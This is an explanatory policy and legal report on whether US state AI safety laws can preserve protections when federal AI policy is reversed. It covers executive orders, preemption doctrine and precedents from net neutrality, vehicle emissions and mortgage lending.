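# State AI laws as a hedge against federal policy reversal in the United States

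## What changed in federal AI policy after 2023, and what power do states have?

State AI laws regulate companies that build or use artificial intelligence. A few, beginning with California's SB 53 in 2025, impose safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Congress has passed nothing comparable. As of October 2026, no federal statute broadly regulated the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). National policy has come from presidential orders and company promises, which can lapse quickly.

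Supporters of state AI legislation see it as a hedge, a second source of protection that is likely to hold if the federal government reverses its policy. A reversal happens when a new president, Congress or agency leadership withdraws a national policy or replaces it with its opposite. One took place on 20 January 2025.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it told federal agencies to write guidance, run pilot projects or prepare reports, but section 4.2 imposed requirements on private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model with abilities that could seriously threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Each company had to report its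 current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), and how it protected both the training and the weights from intruders. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, the company had to report any results on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence operations and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not prohibit a company from releasing a model that performed badly in these tests.

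Biden's order tied the reporting duty to computing power. Until Commerce chose other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that minimum size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order ended, because state legislatures adopted it to define a frontier model.

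The legal basis for all this was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel reports, including safety test results, according to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). That September the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding this reporting duty to the Code of Federal Regulations. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wanted developers to file quarterly notices covering their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

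Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes it in one line, as item (ggg) in a list of rescissions. The White House later counted 78 orders and memoranda on that list in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The preamble to Executive Order 14148 criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy. It contains no argument about AI, including whether the government should know the results of safety tests.

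Three days later, Trump issued a replacement order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. The text in the Federal Register (2025) describes certain existing AI policies as obstacles to innovation and sets a new goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days and to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that conflicted with the new goal, and to grant every available exemption until they could do so. Congress had no vote on these changes. It received a letter about them, reproduced in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), because parts of Biden's order had relied on emergency powers whose use a president must report.

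The government kept its AI testing body but changed its name and focus. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023 to evaluate advanced models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) promotes the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists these as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. According to NIST (2025), the center remained inside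 NIST as the industry's main point of contact with the government.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it gave CAISI the lead on national-security assessments of models and directed regulators to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law. The plan also recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. It imposed no new safety duties on developers.

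In practice, the reversal changed testing less than Lutnick's language would suggest. Tom's Hardware judged that the center's core work had stayed largely the same, and by May 2026 every major American frontier laboratory had agreed to let it examine models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations and says developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which allows more thorough testing. But participation is voluntary, and the center has no permanent basis in law. Collin Burns lost the job of director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center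 for AI safety* (2026).

Federal policy has also shifted within a single administration. In May 2026, Trump's staff were reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. In August, officials met the leading companies at the White House to settle how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end the confusion. It led to a voluntary testing framework, but a month later the White House still had not released the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can hardly judge whether a company is following the framework.

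Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public one-page text of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he told agencies to use it the same day.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. On paper this goes further than Biden's reporting duty, which did not require an outside evaluator. But the government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord*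 points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The press calls him the "AI czar", an informal title that the investor David Sacks held before him. Clayton has emphasized speed, telling the Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first is high (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

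### Why an order can go in a day and a statute cannot

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the relevant power, and a president can revoke it by signing another. Trump's revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restore the reporting duties just as quickly, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

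Repealing a federal statute requires passing another one. The House and the Senate must both pass the repeal in identical words, and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override the veto. Most bills in the Senate also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even after that large swing, the party is four votes short of ending a Senate debate alone and far short of overriding a veto. These thresholds would make a federal AI safety statute hard to repeal, and they also help explain why Congress hasn't passed one.

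Agency regulations fall between the two. An agency that wants to cancel a final rule must usually publish the change, take comments and give reasons that can hold up in court. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's cancellation of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had made its 2024 proposal final, Trump's officials would probably have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it. Even then, the final rule might have given little protection, because agencies were instructed to grant exemptions while the repeal was under way.

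### What states may do, and when federal law displaces it

States do not need federal permission to legislate. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the remainder to the states or the people. The reserved powers include the police power, which is the general authority to make laws for health, safety and welfare. States use it to require vaccinations, adopt building codes and set speed limits, and it is the natural basis for a state law on AI safety. The Constitution limits how states use this power, for instance through the First Amendment.

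Congress can also legislate on AI, chiefly through its power over interstate commerce. If a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law displaces it under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI. This displacement is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law, and so can an agency acting within the authority Congress gave it. A president's policy preference cannot preempt state law by itself, so Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which targets state AI laws, relies on lawsuits and funding conditions.

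Courts recognize three ways in which a federal law can preempt a state one:

- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. If it enacted that no state may enforce a law on the testing of frontier models, a state testing requirement would fall by virtue of those words.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that a court infers Congress left the states no room. If Congress required a federal license for every frontier model, with federal inspectors and federal tests, a court might strike down even an identical state license.
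- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. If a federal act made reports of AI security incidents confidential, a state could not order developers to publish them.

Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court has generally presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as safety, unless that purpose was clear. This presumption against preemption has weakened, and in 2016 the Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause.

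Federal inaction does not by itself block state law, and this matters most for the hedge. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards for motorboats and decided not to require them. The manufacturer argued that this decision blocked a state-law suit over a death that a guard might have prevented. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that declining to regulate was not the same as forbidding states to do so. It left open the possibility that an agency with the necessary authority could decide that nobody should regulate a subject. But revoking Executive Order 14110 removed a federal duty without creating any federal law that a state statute could conflict with.

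When Congress does act, the effect on states depends on how much state law it displaces. Suppose it required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while one state allowed a week and another only 24 hours. Floor preemption would override the one-week rule but leave the 24-hour rule in force. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was revising a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to displace only less stringent state laws. Ceiling preemption would also override the 24-hour rule, because no state could be stricter than Congress. A moratorium would bar states from making or enforcing their rules for a set number of years, even if Congress had set no rule of its own. Any of these could include a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the federal act leaves untouched.

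A federal floor lets states set stricter duties, and those duties remain in force if the federal government later repeals its own. A federal ceiling bars stricter state duties, so the public depends on whoever runs the federal program. A moratorium on state laws can leave the public without either federal or state duties to protect it.

State politicians already argue publicly for state law as a hedge. A week before the White House Accord, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promoted her state's AI safety law by saying that the Trump administration "continues to ignore the issue of AI safety", according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The argument rests on the empirical claim that state law keeps safety duties in force when federal policy lapses. The events of January 2025 cannot show whether this is true, because no state had a frontier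 AI safety statute in force on the day Trump revoked Biden's order and the federal duty ended.

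## When does a second level of government make a protection more durable?

In *Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison described the United States as a "compound republic" in which the people divide power between state and federal governments, and each government divides its share among separate departments. He called this a "double security" for the people's rights because the governments would control each other while each also controlled itself.

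Madison was worried about officials who abuse their power. State AI laws are a hedge against a different failure, in which federal officials stop using a power that protected people from private companies. To restore that protection, a state has to pass and enforce a rule of its own, because restraining the federal government would not bring it back. Madison's passage does not explain why a state would do this just when the federal government stops.

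### Why states step in

Party competition gives states a motive to resist federal policy. *Partisan Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen, 2014) argues that states mostly challenge national policy when the party that runs them is out of power in Washington, not because state governments are inherently opposed to the federal one. After Congress passed President Obama's health insurance law in 2010, Republican officials from 27 states argued in court that it violated state sovereignty, while Democratic officials from 13 states defended it. The parties swapped sides over same-sex marriage, when Democratic Massachusetts invoked state sovereignty against a federal definition of marriage that a group of Republican-led states defended.

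One of Bulman-Pozen's cases looks much like a hedge. In 2001 President George W. Bush barred federal money for research on new embryonic stem cell lines. Congress later voted to lift the restriction, but he vetoed the bill. Between 2004 and 2008 eight states passed laws to encourage and fund the research, and California's voters alone authorized $3 billion. When Obama took office, he brought federal policy into line with those states. The states had kept the policy going under a president who opposed it, although the first of their laws came about three years after Bush's decision. Their task was also legally easy. Bush had cut off federal money without prohibiting the research, so a state only had to spend its own, whereas a state that imposes duties on companies gives them a reason to sue.

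Party competition makes it fairly likely that some state will act. Only a few states need to act, and one party often controls an entire state government. In 2013, when Congress was often deadlocked, 25 states had legislative majorities large enough to override a governor's veto.

But this support for state power is opportunistic. Gardner (2014) largely accepts Bulman-Pozen's description but fears that party-driven federalism will undermine the protection of liberty. Bulman-Pozen herself allows that a reader could accept her account and still think party-driven federalism is harmful. In practice, party competition helps the hedge only where the parties disagree. If both parties lose interest in a protection, competition between them gives no state a reason to restore it.

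States can also experiment to work out what a protection should contain. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote the most famous defense of such experiments in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and Ernest Liebmann had gone into the business without one. The Court sided with him, holding that making ice was a private business in which a legislature could not limit the number of competitors. Brandeis thought judges should leave states more room, and wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Courts now let legislatures regulate business much more freely, and the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* describes the decision as effectively superseded, though never overruled.

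State experimentation makes a protection more durable only indirectly. While one state enforces a rule, other states can copy it, and a later Congress can see how it worked. This learning benefits from states trying different rules, but a hedge needs at least one adequate rule in force when the federal one lapses.

How easily Washington can stop a state depends partly on where the state's power comes from. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009), in *Uncooperative Federalism*, study states that resist federal policy while helping to carry it out. They call this "the power of the servant", and they trace it to three sources:

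- The federal government depends on state officials to run many of its programs and could not easily replace them.
- Regular contact with federal officials gives state officials the knowledge and relationships they need to influence a program.
- State officials answer to their own voters as well as to Washington, so they have both a reason to resist and political support for doing so.

Welfare policy shows how far this power can reach. From 1962, federal law let states obtain waivers to experiment within the national program of aid to poor families. Wisconsin used its waivers for a project that required recipients to look for work and ended their benefits after two years. By 1996, 46 states had obtained waivers, and that year Congress adopted most of what Wisconsin and Michigan had been trying to achieve.

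Bulman-Pozen and Gerken acknowledge that the power a state gains by administering a federal program lasts only while the federal government chooses not to remove it. State frontier AI laws rest instead on the states' own police power, and there is no national AI safety program for states to run. The federal government therefore can't end these laws by withdrawing permission, as it can with California's vehicle emission standards, which require a federal waiver. But federal officials also don't depend on the states to carry out AI policy, so the states have less bargaining power.

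### A simple model of the hedge

A few probabilities help to show when a state law adds much protection. Take a safety duty that federal policy has imposed, and consider some future year. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the federal protection is absent;
- *s* be the chance that a state law imposing the same duty exists when the federal protection is absent;
- *q* be the chance that Congress, a court or the executive branch then blocks that state law.

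Coverage, the chance that at least one of the two protections is in force, is:

*(1 − p) + p · s · (1 − q)*

The first term is the chance that the federal protection holds. The second is the chance that it has lapsed but a state law exists and has survived.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. Suppose the federal protection is as likely to be absent as present, so *p* is 0.5. Without state laws, coverage is 0.5. If *s* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, coverage rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.86. If *q* is 0.6 instead, coverage is 0.66, so state laws add 0.16 rather than 0.36.

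This assumes that the state law fully replaces the federal protection, but a state law may cover fewer companies, demand less of them, or have a smaller staff to enforce it. Multiplying the second term by *v*, the share of the federal protection that the state law replaces, gives the average amount of protection instead of a probability, with 1 meaning the full federal level all the time. If *q* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.3, the average is 0.5 + (0.36 × 0.3), or about 0.61. That is lower than the 0.66 from a full replacement that opponents are more likely than not to block. A state legislature that weakens its bill to avoid a federal challenge can therefore end up with less protection on average than if it had taken the risk.

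The state's contribution is several factors multiplied together, so one low factor is enough to make it small. A strong law that the federal government would nearly always block adds almost nothing, and so does a secure law that requires very little of companies.

### When both protections fail together

The hedge's main weakness is that federal and state protections tend to fail together. A federal government that drops a protection often objects to the duty itself, so it's also more likely to attack a state law that imposes the same duty. An average over all years is therefore a misleading estimate of *q*. Suppose that friendly administrations never block state laws, hostile ones block 60 percent of them, and each kind governs half the time. The average rate of blocking is 30 percent, which implies coverage of 0.78. But the state law matters only in the hostile years, when *q* is 0.6, so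 the correct figure is 0.66.

The pattern has already appeared in AI policy, where Trump revoked Biden's order and within a year issued an order against state AI laws. The record in climate policy is longer. Bulman-Pozen describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took no action on climate change under Bush and in 2008 refused California the waiver it needed to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The next administration granted the waiver.

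In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026) predicts that states will try to fill the gap. Legal Planet's *Federal Preemption* reports that the administration and its allies are attacking state climate laws as preempted by federal law.

An administration that wants to block a state law may lack the legal means to do so. Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) concludes from a recent Supreme Court ruling that, to defeat a state climate law, the administration will generally have to identify a specific federal statute that rules out state regulation. Otherwise, it must show that a uniquely federal interest is at stake and that the state law significantly conflicts with an identifiable federal policy or interest.

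So *q* depends heavily on who carries out the reversal. If a president only revokes a protection, as Trump did, *q* may stay fairly low however hostile the president is. If Congress repeals a protection, the same majority can forbid state substitutes in the same bill, which would push *q* close to 1. The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes repeal by Congress less likely, but a state law would offer little help if it happened.

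States have some recourse even after Congress preempts their laws. LeClercq (2025) describes bills that states use to signal resistance, recruit other states and present a united position to Congress, as they have done over federally mandated daylight-saving time. LeClercq does not regard these bills as a cure-all. They may eventually lead Congress to change the federal law, but they don't restore the blocked protection in the meantime.

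Correlation also helps the hedge, because when one party drops a protection that the other supports, states run by the supporting party have more reason to legislate, as they did on stem cells. The same conflict can therefore raise both *s* and *q*, and the hedge improves only if the new state laws outnumber or outlast the ones that the federal government blocks.

### Could state laws leave the public worse off?

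The model takes the federal government's behavior as given and covers one state law at a time. But a state law may influence what other states and Congress do, and some of those reactions could reduce protection.

States may compete for employers by loosening their rules, which is known as a race to the bottom. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) recounts that heavily polluted states led the campaign for federal air quality standards partly because they feared such a race. Scholars still disagree about whether these races happen and how much harm they do. The danger is greatest where a company can escape a rule by moving its factory or office. If a rule applies to everyone who sells in the state, moving does not help the company, and the state has less to gain from relaxing the rule. Fear of a race to the bottom is a good argument for a federal floor, but a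 poor one against state law once the federal government has withdrawn, because even a lax state standard requires more of companies than no standard would.

State action might also reduce the pressure for a federal law. Voters who have protection at home may stop demanding it from Congress, and members of Congress can claim that the states are handling the problem. DeShazo and Freeman found the opposite in climate policy. State rules did too little to satisfy environmentalists, who kept lobbying Congress, but troubled companies enough that they began to want a single national rule. With both sides asking for federal action, DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass climate legislation that would probably include a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on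 it. The case is good evidence that state laws can lead both sides to seek a federal law, but also shows that this may not be enough to pass one. Welfare reform is a better example of state policy becoming federal law.

When industry does go to Congress, it may ask for a weak federal law that displaces the states. Under the theory that DeShazo and Freeman call "defensive preemption", companies that face inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws come to prefer federal regulation, provided that states cannot exceed it. Two decades earlier, Elliott, Ackerman and Millian had used this reasoning to argue that the first significant federal air pollution laws came about partly because the automobile and soft-coal industries wanted uniform federal standards to protect them from the states. A successful state law can therefore lead to its own displacement if it prompts companies to seek a federal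 ceiling.

Whether the public loses from such a bargain depends on how protective the federal law is. Suppose Congress passes a statute that permanently bans state rules and cuts the risk of having no federal protection from 0.5 to 0.2. The remaining risk is that a hostile administration doesn't enforce the statute, while the ban on state rules still applies. If the statute is as protective as the original federal policy, its value in the model is 0.8, well above the 0.61 from a weak state law and not far below the 0.86 from a strong one that the federal government rarely blocks. If the statute is only half as protective, its value is 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from having the original federal policy half the time and no state law.

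This supports a single national rule where that rule is strong and state laws are weak, but it does not show that the rule has to be a ceiling. If Congress passed the same full-strength statute as a floor, with strong state laws still behind it (*s* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1), the value would rise from 0.8 to about 0.94. Companies may refuse to support a floor, since they want Congress to end stricter state rules. But supporters of state law can then demand a stronger federal statute in exchange for giving up those rules.

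## What happened when states kept rules that Washington dropped in other fields?

States fought Washington over protective laws in other fields long before the dispute over AI. California's net neutrality law is still in force. Federal permission for the state's vehicle emission standards has depended on which party holds the White House, and in 2025 Congress revoked it for the newest standards. State laws against predatory mortgages stopped applying to national banks in 2004, a few years before the housing market collapsed. Three well-known disputes can't show how often such laws fail, but the reasons for each result are clear enough to compare with AI.

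### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking lawful websites, slowing their traffic or selling them faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted such rules in 2015. It got the authority by classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service", which the Communications Act lets it regulate heavily. In December 2017, after the presidency had changed hands, a new FCC majority voted to reclassify broadband as an "information service", over which the agency has far less power. The 2015 rules ended in June 2018.

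When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, it also tried to stop states from bringing them back. The repeal order's Preemption Directive would have barred states from imposing any rule that the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or any rule stricter than the order (Inside Global Tech, 2019). California still passed its own law, SB 822, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in September 2018. The Justice Department sued the same day. According to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law, Shifts Focus to FCC* (2022), the law essentially codified the 2015 federal rules. It forbids providers to block or degrade lawful traffic, sell priority, or interfere unreasonably with a customer's access to the internet.

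The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld nearly all of the repeal but struck down the directive in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). Mozilla, several other companies and a group of states had brought the challenge. The court reasoned that the FCC's power to write detailed broadband rules, and to override state rules that conflicted with them, had come from the telecommunications category. The FCC gave up both powers when it moved broadband out of that category. The agency had long used its own decision not to regulate information services to keep states from regulating them, and the Federalist Society described *Mozilla* as a serious obstacle to that policy.

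*Mozilla* left individual state laws open to challenge. *Administrative Law Recent Case*, a commentary on the Harvard Law Review's website, stresses that the court had only stopped the FCC from blocking every state at once and in advance. A provider could still argue that one state's law conflicted with the repeal order. Industry associations made that argument against SB 822, saying that California was undermining a federal policy of light regulation, but they lost in the Ninth Circuit's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The judges answered that the FCC had no authority to regulate broadband in this way, so its preference for leaving broadband alone could not displace a state law either.

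The ruling upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend SB 822 while the case continued, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) pointed out, but did not finally decide whether the law was valid. The associations dropped their suit a few months later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the decision binds federal courts only in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, including Washington and Oregon, which have their own net neutrality laws. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about the underlying principle. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit stopped Minnesota from regulating an internet telephone service because that would conflict with the federal policy of leaving information services unregulated. In 2024 the Second Circuit took a view closer to California's when it upheld a New York law that requires cheap broadband for poor households.

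The FCC voted to restore its own rules in April 2024, under President Biden, but they never took effect. The Sixth Circuit suspended them ten days before most were due to start and set them aside on 2 January 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) recounts. Courts had deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit then read the Communications Act for itself and held that the FCC must treat broadband as an information service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025).

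That decision makes the state laws more important, because a future FCC can no longer bring back the federal rules by changing broadband's category. It probably also makes them safer, because an agency that has to treat broadband as an information service has little power to preempt state laws under the reasoning of *Mozilla* and *ACA Connects*. Perkins Coie concluded that the California and Washington laws remained unaffected and might still lead companies with nationwide networks to follow similar practices everywhere. AT&T had already changed one practice nationwide when SB 822 took effect in 2021, ending a program in which businesses paid to keep their content from counting toward customers' data limits.

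However, SB 822 did not take effect until March 2021. That was 33 months after the federal rules ended, a delay equal to most of a presidential term. California had agreed not to enforce the law while *Mozilla* was pending, and then had to wait for a judge to reject the industry's request for an injunction.

### Vehicle emissions

California needs a federal waiver for its car standards because in 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Congress made an exception for California, which had started regulating a decade earlier. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains how the exception works. California must find that its standards, taken together, protect health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA must then waive preemption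 unless it concludes that this finding was arbitrary, that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with a section of the Clean Air Act on federal vehicle rules.

Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards without their own waiver. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California's air regulator estimated that the states following its standards accounted for 39.7 percent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

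For decades the arrangement was fairly stable. The EPA granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one in full, in 2008. In 2013 it approved a California program that limited greenhouse gases from cars and required manufacturers to sell some zero-emission vehicles. The first Trump administration withdrew approval for both requirements in September 2019, while it was loosening the federal standard and working to make it the only one nationwide. The Biden administration restored the approval in March 2022.

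Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen kept to the California program voluntarily. They agreed with the state to continue reducing emissions, partly because they had already paid to update their fleets and saw growing demand for electric cars. Such agreements can partly fill a gap in the law, but they may not last once the companies no longer want them. Truck manufacturers promised California in 2023 to meet its standards whatever happened to the state's legal authority. In 2025 four of them sued to get out of the deal, the federal government joined on their side, and a judge granted part of the preliminary injunction they wanted.

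Congress did more lasting damage in 2025 with the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law lets Congress cancel an agency rule with a resolution that needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. It limits Senate debate to ten hours, so a minority cannot filibuster. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it.

The EPA had always treated California's waivers as orders, which decide one applicant's request, rather than as rules. But in February 2025 it sent three of them to Congress as rules. They covered standards for new cars from model year 2026, required sales of zero-emission trucks, and smog-forming pollution from heavy vehicles. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, concluded that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate's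 leaders got around this advice by holding a procedural vote that allowed resolutions overturning the waivers to use the fast-track process for rules. The resolutions passed by slim majorities, and President Trump signed all three on 12 June 2025. A friendly EPA could undo the 2019 withdrawal, but it probably cannot reissue these three waivers without a new act of Congress.

California and ten other states sued the same day. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). In late October 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's docket summary for *California v. United States* listed no decision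 on the government's motion to dismiss.

The EPA meanwhile targeted older waivers, sending Congress four more in June 2026, the earliest from 2009, and two on ships and harbor craft in July. This time California asked for an injunction before Congress had voted. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to withdraw its reclassification of the four waivers. She accused the agency of "Orwellian doublethink" for arguing both that it had determined the waivers to be rules and that it had merely sent Congress a report. A week later California asked for a similar order on the other two waivers (Mealey's, *Calif. Seeks Injunction For 2 Later-Filed EPA Reclassifications In CAA Waiver Suit*, 2026), and in October it asked the court to void the EPA's moves altogether (Chiem, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*, 2026).

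The administration has asked the D.C. Circuit to let the EPA proceed (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups made the same request in early November and argued that courts cannot review the matter (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). Even if California wins this appeal, it may not recover the three waivers it lost in 2025. The law professor Ann Carlson notes that judges may be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency's decision (Legal Planet, *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers*).

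The Senate's 60-vote threshold therefore protected the waivers less than one might have expected. State AI laws are less exposed to this maneuver, because SB 53 has no federal waiver for Congress to cancel. But the Senate majority disregarded both its parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office to cancel the waivers, so the Senate's usual procedures are a weaker defense than a constitutional limit would be.

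### Mortgage lending

In the mortgage case, states began by adding protections to a thin federal law rather than replacing a rule that Washington had repealed. North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory home loans in 1999. Laws of this kind restricted practices such as heavy penalties for early repayment, large final "balloon" payments and lending without checking whether the borrower could repay. White, Reid and colleagues report in *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* that by the end of 2007, 30 states and the District of Columbia had some law on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit.

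The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, objected to these laws. In 2003 it declared that Georgia's lending act did not apply to national banks' mortgages. Early in 2004 it adopted a general rule that exempted national banks from state laws on the terms of credit. The OCC argued that the growing number of state laws imposed substantial costs, especially on smaller banks that operated in several states and had fewer loans to spread them over. The rule barred national banks from lending mainly on the resale value of a borrower's home without regard to whether the borrower could repay, but it left out many of the specific limits in the stricter state laws.

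A federal exemption is attractive to companies that can choose their regulator. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks from state to national charters in 2004. The OCC also had a financial interest in attracting them, since it is funded by fees from the banks it supervises.

The Supreme Court extended the exemption to national banks' non-bank subsidiaries in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007). Wachovia, a national bank, made home loans through a subsidiary that North Carolina had chartered as an ordinary company. Michigan wanted the subsidiary to register with the state and submit to state inspections. The Court ruled 5–3 that the subsidiary answered to the OCC as its parent did, so Michigan could not supervise its mortgage business.

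Preemption of this kind frees some lenders in a state from a law that still binds their competitors, so researchers can compare the two groups. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, used differences in state law and in lenders' regulators to isolate the effect. In states with strict laws, the OCC's 2004 rule gave national banks much more freedom but gave state-regulated lenders none. In states without such laws, it changed much less for either group. If national banks' loans got worse relative to their competitors' mainly in the strict states, a nationwide housing boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

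The group had published an earlier version of the research at the University of North Carolina as *The Preemption Effect* (2010). That version found more defaults and riskier lending at the exempted banks than at other lenders, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010). Roberto Quercia, one of the researchers, said in National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds* that preemption had led federally insured banks to do riskier business than they would otherwise have done.

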